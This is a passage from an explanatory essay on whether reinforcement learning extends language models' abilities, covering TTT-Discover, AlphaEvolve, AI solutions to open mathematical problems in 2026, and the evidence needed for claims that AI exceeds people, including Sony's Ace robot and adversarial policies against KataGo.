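|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

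In the first two columns, the trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. But the last column suggests that training had two separable effects, improving some decisions and making the model's attempts more alike. Using only the improved decisions kept much of the starting model's variety.

The combination's 6-point lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the starting model could be chance. The comparison also gives each method the same number of attempts, even though the combination uses more computation per token because it runs both models. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the starting model could never have found, because 256 attempts can't cover everything a model might write.

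### When reliability amounts to a new ability

A model that gets each step of a problem right 30 per cent of the time will get five steps right in a row

0.3⁵ = 0.0024

or about once in 400 attempts, if the steps are independent. If training raises the rate for each step to 70 per cent, the model gets all five right 17 per cent of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that this is how rewards for right answers create new abilities.

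The experiment used invented systems of algebra, so that the models couldn't have seen the problems before. In one system, an object is three letters, and combining two objects adds their corresponding letters by position in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models were trained only on single operations, then tested on chains of two to five.

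Wang and colleagues selected the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6 per cent of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent on the problems they solved that often. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on the whole chain fairly well, as the argument requires.

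Critics could reply that the starting model already had these abilities. With a success rate of 0.24 per cent on a five-step problem, it would have about a 91 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. For short chains, then, the disagreement is mainly about how many failures count as an inability.

The reply is much weaker for long chains of steps. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time would complete 50 steps about once in 10²⁶ attempts, so in practice it would never finish, even though it could already do every step. If training raised the rate to 99 per cent per step, the model would finish 61 per cent of the time. A long proof or a large program can have 50 steps, so making each step more reliable could take a model far beyond its starting point even if training adds no new kind of step.

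Training can also make a model less reliable. The Llama and Gemma models improved greatly on operations they had been bad at but got worse at some they had been good at. The training objective is an average, so a large gain on common problems can outweigh a loss on rare ones. In the two-problem example, the average rises from 2 to 40 per cent even though the model stops solving the geometry problem altogether.

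### Problems that give no signal

The usual training method for reasoning models, a form of policy gradient called GRPO, makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show where this leaves the hardest problems. Each attempt has an advantage of

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

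If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so training makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. This happens in 85 per cent of groups for a problem that the model solves 2 per cent of the time, so the model learns least often from the problems that could improve it most.

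Cai and colleagues tried to get round this by adding a little teaching. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They then chose 20 problems near the limit, half just inside it and half just outside, and trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to them. Next, they used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran the whole cycle three times with each of five models.

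The new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Adding up the five models' results, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts, and the models trained with the new method solved 226 of these. The trained models failed on 350 problems in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

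The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so these results don't show that reward alone can take a model past its starting point. They agree with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model adds something. They also show that the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning depends on the model. It reduced a Llama model's pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 53 to 37 per cent, but raised Qwen3-8B's score from 23 to 37 per cent without any teacher.

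Some of the gains may reflect the test conditions more than better reasoning. Cai and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 0 for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, while Zhang and colleagues measured about 20 per cent for the base version of the same model. If a model starts at 0 because it runs out of space or puts its answer in the wrong form, training can raise its score by correcting that. The two studies used different settings, so the sizes of their gains are hard to compare, but many of the models in both solved more problems after some form of training.

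### A good average or one record

A model can learn from failed attempts if the score reflects how close each one came to succeeding. Suppose the task is to write a fast program and the record is 1 second. An attempt that takes 3 seconds scores better than one that takes 5, so training can favour it long before any attempt beats the record. But training usually maximises the average reward, which is a poor objective for breaking records.

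Suppose that policy A always scores 0.9. Policy B usually scores 0.5, but once in 100 tries it scores 1.1. The record is 1.0. Policy A has the better average, 0.9 against 0.506, so ordinary reinforcement learning would favour it, and it will never break the record. The chance that policy B breaks the record at least once in 512 tries is

1 − 0.99⁵¹² = 99.4%

Policy A is better for a chatbot or a self-driving car, because users experience every attempt. But a mathematician looking for one better construction needs only one of the 512 attempts to succeed, and can discard the rest.

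Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, built a method for this situation, called TTT-Discover. It gives an existing language model a single unsolved problem and trains it on its own attempts at that problem. The aim is to produce one excellent solution, so it doesn't matter if the model becomes worse at everything else. They define a discovery as finding a solution s with

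R(s) > r_sota

where R is the score and r_sota is the best score anyone has achieved so far. A bigger margin means a more significant discovery.

In place of the average reward, their objective is

J = log of the average of e^(βR)

The exponential gives high scores extra weight, and β sets how much. The objective favours policy B over policy A once β exceeds about 23.

The effect on a single training step can be large. Suppose three attempts score 0, 0.95 and 1. With the average reward as the objective, their advantages are −0.65, 0.30 and 0.35, so training strengthens the two good attempts almost equally. With β = 20, the advantages are −1, −0.19 and 1.19, so training strengthens only the best attempt and makes the second-best less likely. A large β can make early training unstable, while a small one gives too weak a signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts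 β during training. It also penalises moving too far from the starting model.

The other main part of the method is reuse. Every solution goes into a store, and new attempts start from stored ones instead of from nothing, so improvements can build up over many attempts. The program picks the starting points by a rule similar to the one in AlphaGo's search:

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best score reached from this solution rather than the average, for the same reason as before. P is higher for solutions that rank higher in the store, T is the number of expansions so far, n is how many of them involved this solution or its descendants, and c sets the weight of exploration. After 99 expansions the square root is 10. If P is 0.1, an untried solution gets a bonus of c, while one with nine expansions gets a tenth of that. The rule therefore mostly chooses good solutions but also returns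 to ones that have had few expansions.

### What training on one problem achieved

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps with 512 attempts per step, at a cost of about $500 per run. For comparison, they gave the untrained model the same total of 25,600 attempts and kept the best one.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 untrained attempts | TTT-Discover |
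|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Program for an A100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 4,532 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
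| Geometry programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The difference between training and repeated attempts is clearest for the chip programs, which carry out a calculation that AlphaFold depends on. On the H100, the best program from repeated attempts without training took almost four times as long as the best human program, while TTT-Discover's was 15 per cent faster than the human one. Programs were timed only on H100 chips during training, but TTT-Discover's program also ran about twice as fast as the best human program on the A100.

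Erdős's 1955 problem involves dividing the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. Subtracting every number in the second group from every number in the first gives a list of differences, and the aim is to keep the count of the most common difference low. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, but with {1, 4} and {2, 3} no difference occurs more than once. Mathematicians want to find the smallest possible count as a share of n when n is very large.

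TTT-Discover lowered the upper bound on this share by 16 times as much as the previous AI improvement had. The lower bound is 0.379005, so the new result closed only about 2.5 per cent of the remaining gap between the two bounds. Attempts without training also beat the old record, so training was necessary only for the larger improvement.

TTT-Discover didn't set a record on every problem. It fell just short of the record on the second autocorrelation inequality, matched the best known results for packing circles into a square, and did no better than the leading human program in another chip contest. It won the geometry contest by about a hundredth of one per cent, after starting from another AI system's program that would have come fifth. The contest organisers who reviewed its program for the H100 and A100 thought that its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

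To find out which parts of the method mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed them one at a time on the H100 problem.

| Method | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Reuse, with training on the average reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse, without training | 2,061 |
| Training on the best attempts, without reuse | 5,274 |
| Neither training nor reuse | 5,352 |

Training made hardly any difference without reuse, and reuse alone didn't reach the human record of 1,371. The comparison with 25,600 untrained attempts therefore measures the effect of training and reuse together. Because the number of attempts was limited, it also can't show that the starting model would never have found the same program. Training on the average reward was barely better than no training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be luck, but the large ones support the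 argument for an objective that favours the best attempts.

### AlphaEvolve and search with a fixed model

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, also looks for record-breaking solutions but never changes the language model's parameters. It stores earlier programs with their scores and puts promising ones into new prompts. The model then proposes changes to these programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best go back into the store. People choose the rules for combining and varying programs, partly by analogy with biological evolution. The prompts improve as the store does, but the model responds to a given prompt the same way at the end of the search as at the beginning.

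AlphaEvolve improved on the best human bounds for Erdős's problem and both autocorrelation inequalities, and it still has the better result on the second inequality in the table. A system can therefore surpass any human result, and what its model would produce in one attempt, without further training. The improvement accumulates in the stored programs instead of the model's parameters.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare a fixed model to a student who keeps guessing but never absorbs the ideas behind an assignment. They also ran OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and number of attempts as their own method. OpenEvolve did worse on all three mathematical bounds, but the comparison was not entirely fair because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer.

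Training with a high β concentrates attempts on whatever scores best now, so it may miss approaches that score poorly at first but could lead to better results. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a second reward for unexpected choices. A small network learns to predict how each token will change the language model's internal state. When the model picks a token other than the most probable one, it gets a bonus if the change was unusually hard to predict and a penalty if it was easy. The bonus shrinks during training. Averaged over three runs, this method did better than training with the task's score alone on five of six mathematical problems and equalled the best known result on circle packing. It also produced more varied programs, although two programs can look different and still use the same idea.

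### Open mathematical problems in 2026

TTT-Discover works only when solutions can be scored by degree. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave all-or-nothing rewards to future work. Many open problems in mathematics have only this kind of reward, because a proof is either valid or invalid. Other AI systems solved a large number of such problems in 2026.

An OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős's about distances between points. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried and failed to disprove it, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its Astra model. The tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help,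 and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

In September another unreleased OpenAI model solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, but the company denied it, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Checking the proof doesn't settle who first had the ideas.

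On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several of the best-known, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science, and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Another manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped to prove the full hypothesis in November.

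About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one argument also undermined two papers that relied on it. It corrected 14 others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

The model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each group of results came from one problem, about one problem in eleven led to something OpenAI thought worth publishing. For mathematics, as for policy B, the successes matter even if they are a small share of the attempts. The failures would still be useful for judging what the model can do, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems it couldn't solve.

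Also in October, OpenAI published a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. The new method reduces it to 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, which can be large, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows would take a billion steps instead of the trillion needed by the school method. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, though many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). A search for higher scores could in principle have found the faster method, but only a proof could establish that its exponent is the lowest possible.

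*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong (djbinder, December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, although AI might be expected to do best at counterexamples because a program can search for and test them.

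OpenAI has published more about running the model behind the 722 manuscripts than about training it. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and used as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results, but not its prompts or name. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes an earlier system, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, only as a general-purpose reasoning model.

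The solved problems show that finished AI systems can produce proofs that no person had found. To find out how much reinforcement learning contributed, someone would have to give the starting model the same problems and computing time. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

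## What it takes to show that a system exceeds people

Nobody had proved the theorems in OpenAI's manuscripts before, so a valid proof was enough to show that a machine had done something no person had. Most claims of superhuman performance are comparisons, and they need more support. "AI beats people at table tennis" doesn't specify which people, under what rules, or whether it wins most matches or all of them. A complete claim includes the task, the measure, the people, the conditions, and whether the result describes average or worst-case performance, because changing any of these can change whether the system exceeds people.

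### The task and the measure

Models that do well at mathematics and programming can fail at puzzles that most people would find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 puzzles, or 10.6 per cent, and none in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5, which ranks high on tests of reasoning and coding, solved 3.5 per cent. Three people are too few to show how adults in general would score, but even the lowest scorer solved 80 of the 85, so chance can't explain the gap. Newer models may do better.

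The exam gives credit only for exact answers. If there are 12 loops, a model that answers 11 scores the same as one that answers 40. If the models' wrong answers are usually close, a measure that counted the size of each error would show a much smaller gap between the models and people.

Accounting for speed can also reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a programmer fixes 90 per cent of bugs and takes an hour over each, while a system fixes 60 per cent and takes a minute. The programmer is more likely to fix any given bug, but in an eight-hour day the programmer fixes about 7 bugs and the system about 288. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends measuring response speed alongside every ability, because a correct answer that comes too late may be useless. A self-driving car, for example, has to identify a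 hazard before reaching it.

### Which people to compare with

Experts answering questions in their own fields average about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A model that scored 50 per cent would be well below the experts and probably well above most adults, so whether it counts as "human level" depends on who took the test. Researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit as the human comparison, such as graduate students, colleagues or paid online workers.

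Burnell and colleagues propose a standard comparison group made up of a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. These people would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The tasks, which developers would not see beforehand, would cover ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. The resulting profile would give the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability.

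A system that scores below the human median on even one of the ten abilities would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

Few people would be above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the share would be only one in 11. A system at the 99th percentile on a single ability would still be behind about ten people in a sample of 1,000 adults, and the sample probably wouldn't include a leading mathematician or a Go champion. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. Their baseline suits claims about people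 in general, but showing that a system exceeds specialists requires comparing it with specialists.

It is also hard to give people and AI systems the same tools. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system with any tools built into it, since separating the two is often impractical. They admit that this makes the score depend on the software around the model, much as a calculator would make a person seem more intelligent.

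Another approach is to work out how hard each question is for humanity as a whole. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give each question a level of

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly and B sets the size of the steps. With B = 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. A system's level on an ability then has the same meaning whichever benchmark it took.

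Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from existing data, such as the PISA school tests, and ask a language model to adjust for differences in age, schooling, language and health. Suppose that 40 per cent of the pupils in a sample answer a question correctly, which would put the question at level 0.4. If the model estimates that 10 per cent of all people could answer it, the question moves up to level 1. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions made small errors. This check does not cover the final step, from the samples to all of humanity. On the adjusted scales, current AI scores higher on knowledge than on other abilities.

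In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to contests between AI alone and people alone. They argue that these contests push developers towards replacing workers, and that researchers should instead measure how much more people achieve with AI than without it. The two measures can favour different systems. Suppose system A gets 90 answers in 100 right, and a person who reviews its work catches 5 of the 10 mistakes. System B gets 93 right, but its mistakes look so plausible that the same person catches only one. Although B is more accurate alone, the person gets 95 answers right with A and 94 with B. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues that found this kind of conflict, because people struggled to predict how more complex systems would behave.

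But Kulveit and colleagues also cite evidence that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination and trust, so teams aren't always better. They want to keep solo tests, which they consider essential for self-driving cars. Their objection is mainly about what developers should aim for, and a properly run solo comparison can still be accurate. However, it doesn't show that a system works best alone, since one that outperforms every doctor may still do better with a doctor checking its work.

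### Ace and the conditions of a match

Sony's AI division built Ace, a robot arm that learned table tennis by reinforcement learning, and published its first match results in *Nature* in April 2026. The matches had taken place a year earlier, and Ace has improved a great deal since.

| Date | Opponents | Result for Ace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | Won 3 of 5 matches and 7 of 13 games |
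| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost both matches, won 1 of 7 games |
| December 2025 | Two elite players and two professionals | Beat three of the four |
| February–April 2026 | Eight professionals | Won at least one match against seven |

Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) gives the first match results, and SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* gives the games and the December results. "Elite" means a player with over ten years' experience who has competed in regional or national championships in Japan, and the professionals play in the Japanese league. In April 2025, Ace was about level with the elite players and clearly worse than the professionals.

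The 2026 results also depend on the opponent. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won 75 to 100 per cent of its matches in every session against a woman, including Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world. Against the four men, it won 0, 33, 50 and 100 per cent. The only player who never lost to Ace had a best ranking of 296th among men. Hirano thought the robot could be in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with more power or a better serve could break through its defence. Ace has therefore beaten professionals, but there is not yet evidence that it beats the best ones.

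A robot could win at table tennis in ways that would be poor evidence of skill. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told the Associated Press that it would be "very easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot" because a machine could suck in the ball and shoot it back faster than anyone could return it. Sony wanted its robot, Ace, to win through decisions and tactics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis*, it therefore kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week. Ace also plays on a standard table under official rules, whereas earlier robots often needed special ones.

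The later results suggest that the speed limit still had an effect. In the 2026 matches, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals, but with less spin than they could produce. In 2025, its winning shots were much like its average ones, while people beat it mostly with fast topspin.

Other conditions still favoured the robot. Ace has nine cameras around the court and measures spin by following the logo on the ball. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis in 1983, told the Associated Press that a human with two eyes has little chance against this. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's state of mind, which is impossible with Ace. The 2026 professionals were also meeting it for the first time, whereas the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer had three weeks to study Ataraxos. One player, Shiomi, returned three weeks later for a second session and did slightly worse,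 but one player's results are weak evidence about whether people could learn to beat the robot. Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without external umpires.

Ace's hardware changed between 2025 and 2026 as well. Sony AI removed over 4 kilograms from the arm, fitted stronger motors and cut the time needed to detect the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. It also enlarged the neural networks, trained them on shots from real matches, and added a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive. Because Sony AI made these changes together, we can't tell from the match results how much of the improvement came from better decisions and how much from a faster arm.

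### Weak opponents that beat strong Go programs

A program can beat every human champion and still lose almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest public Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

Wang and colleagues made a copy of KataGo that no longer learned, and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games, so training did not require it to imitate KataGo or to become good at Go in general. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with about a thousandth of the computation used to train KataGo.

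Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group and fails to detect that the ring is in danger until the adversary captures all of it. The adversary was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won over 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of the time. The same strategy worked to some extent on other Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

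Amateurs can beat both adversaries, so the results form a cycle: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversaries, and the adversaries beat KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they give each player one number and predict that the player with the higher number will usually win.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

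| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games lost to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Examining 64 positions per move is enough to make the December 2023 version of KataGo superhuman in ordinary play. More search helped it, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that it lost only 27 per cent of games when it examined 65,536 positions per move. But another adversary won 91 per cent of games against it at 512 positions per move by exploiting a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones and gets nothing in return.

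The 42 per cent loss rate understates what the nine rounds of training achieved, because it comes from games against the adversary that had taken part in all nine. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but 4 per cent at 4,096. Defences therefore make attacks harder but do not rule them out. Tseng and colleagues published their final version in April 2025 with the same conclusion, that none of the three defences withstands an opponent who adapts to it.

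The type of network probably isn't at fault, since the rings still worked against the transformer in the last row of the table. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. If a blunder decides only one in a million games between copies of the system, it barely affects the average that training improves, so training hardly corrects it. But an opponent who knows how to set it up can use it in every game. A high win rate against copies is evidence about the positions that copies create, and the copies had little reason to create large rings.

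Self-play doesn't always leave such gaps. *GARIP* (2026) trained small programs on several board games and measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat each finished program. In Connect Four, plain self-play produced a program that lost about 79 per cent of these games, and more training didn't help. In another game, the losses fell steadily from 52 to 28 per cent with more training. The difference seems to depend on whether training keeps cycling through the same strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors, or settles. Pulling the program towards a running average of its past versions helped in the games where plain self-play cycled.

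It is hard to compare the worst-case performance of people and programs fairly. Nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging Go champion to look for weaknesses, and such a search might find some. But people easily learn to defend against the rings after seeing them, while KataGo still lost to variations after training on many examples. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether to keep calling such programs superhuman, and that he and his colleagues had started to qualify the word with "typically". That qualification seems right, because KataGo would still win almost any ordinary tournament, but the exceptions matter to anyone relying on it to win every game.

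### Being right every time

Systems can also fail without an opponent looking for their weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative AI system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one with several steps.

Suppose that two models each score 97 per cent when they try every question once. The first always fails the same 3 per cent of questions and never fails the rest, so it also gets 97 per cent of questions right five times in a row. The second has a 3 per cent chance of failing any question on any try, so it gets five tries in a row right

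0.97⁵ = 0.86

or 86 per cent of the time. A test with one try per question can't tell the two models apart.

Pass@k counts a system as successful if at least one of k tries is right, while a stricter test requires every try to be right. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 99.999 per cent chance of getting at least one of five independent tries right, but only a 59 per cent chance of getting all five right. The second figure matters to a hospital that relies on every answer. People also make slips, so comparisons of consistency should apply the same rule to people and AI systems.

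### DeepMind's argument that there is no human ceiling

Even a well-supported comparison describes only the systems that exist now. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that future progress on a task won't stop when AI reaches the level of the best person. They claim that AI already exceeds people at several tasks, that AI systems are becoming more general, and that nobody has given a principled reason why progress should stop at human level.

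Their examples for the first claim include chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go and protein structure. In chess, they compare the top program's Elo rating of 3,643 in 2024 with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, which gives the program an expected score of 98.8 per cent. The ratings come from separate lists for programs and people, so the percentage is only a rough guide. But no human player is close to the top program, so the conclusion about chess doesn't depend on the exact figure.

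The claim that a system exceeds people needs qualifying in the other examples. IBM's Watson beat two of the best *Jeopardy!* players in 2011, but contestants also compete to press a buzzer first, so its win combined knowledge with quick reactions, the kind of advantage that Sony tried to limit in Ace. In Go, the claim holds for ordinary play but fails against an opponent who knows about the rings. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any scientist can, but scientists who need to be sure can measure a structure in the laboratory, and researchers use such measurements to judge AlphaFold's predictions.

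For DeepMind's purpose, one sound example would be enough to show that human ability is not a limit on machines in general. But no number of examples could show that AI can exceed people at every task, because people already do some tasks as well as possible. For example, no opponent can beat an adult who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, because perfect play always secures at least a draw.

The evidence for the second claim has grown stronger since 2025. Shah and colleagues cited OpenAI's o1, which ranked in the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming problems, but acknowledged that general systems were still well below experts on many tasks. A year later, a general-purpose model was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Results on the visual puzzles show that this progress is uneven, but they don't show that it stops at a human level.

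The third claim rests on a search that found no principled argument for a general ceiling, and Shah and colleagues call their evidence "somewhat anecdotal". There are principled arguments for narrower ceilings, such as the limits on perfect imitation and on learning from judges who underrate a good strategy. Both limits come from the training objective, and a reward for outcomes can remove them. DeepMind's assumption is therefore most secure for tasks with measurable outcomes, such as games, proofs and protein structures. When a system advises a government over decades, the outcomes are slow to appear and people disagree about how to score them. DeepMind's examples give much less reason for confidence in such tasks, and it would also be hard to tell whether a system had overtaken the best human advisers.

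## Results that used to require an organisation

A system that outperforms every individual may still do worse than people working together. No one person could design every part of a smartphone, or forecast tomorrow's weather for the whole world by hand, but organisations routinely do both. Whether a trained system can match an organisation depends on why organisations outperform individuals.

### Why groups outperform individuals

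The simplest advantage of an organisation is more labour. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, to take an example from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. Members can also specialise, so a hospital treats more kinds of illness than any of its doctors could. They pool what they know, because learning from a colleague is usually quicker than working something out alone, and they catch one another's mistakes. An organisation can also work on a problem for longer than any one person's career. The US National Hurricane Center has spent decades improving its forecasts of where storms will go. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues' *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), the center has cut the errors in its one- to three-day Atlantic track forecasts by about 75 per cent in the past couple of decades.

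Psychologists have measured some of these effects since the 1920s. In a 1932 experiment that AI Impacts describes, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. Nobody solved two of the problems, but even on those the groups mostly rejected wrong suggestions, and the rejection usually came from someone other than the proposer. Groups did not always do better. In a 1938 study they were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them, and in a 1952 study groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions.

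Groups can also average their members' estimates. If 100 people guess an object's weight, and their errors are unrelated and typically about 10 kilograms, their average will typically be off by about 1 kilogram. But if they all tend to guess 5 kilograms too high, adding more people won't remove that error.

Another method is to collect many ideas and keep the best. If the quality of people's ideas averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, about one idea in 44 scores above 70. The best of 10 ideas averages 65, the best of 100 averages 75 and the best of 1,000 averages 82. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that the group can tell which idea is best, which may be as hard as coming up with it.

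### What training can build into one system

Training can give one system the knowledge and range of specialisms of a large organisation. A language model learns from text by both lawyers and cryptographers, and the experiments on imitation showed how it can outscore each of them. It can also combine facts from two fields without specialists having to confer. Training with a verifier adds some checking, because the model earns rewards only for solutions that pass the verifier.

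Running more copies of a model provides extra labour, whereas a firm that wants a second human expert has to find one or spend years training one. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, notes that the computing power needed to train a model can also run many copies of it. A stored model remains available after a human expert would have retired, but it doesn't learn from its work unless developers train it further or give it records to read.

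Copies of a model are less useful for checking one another's work. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the errors in a report, and their misses are unrelated, 4 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, 20 per cent get past. Giving the copies different instructions may help, but they still share the blind spots left by their training.

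Extra copies also can't divide up work in which each step depends on the one before. A ten-day weather forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 steps, and the last can't start until the other 39 are complete. Having 40 computers take one step each wouldn't finish the forecast any sooner, though they could produce 40 separate forecasts at once.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

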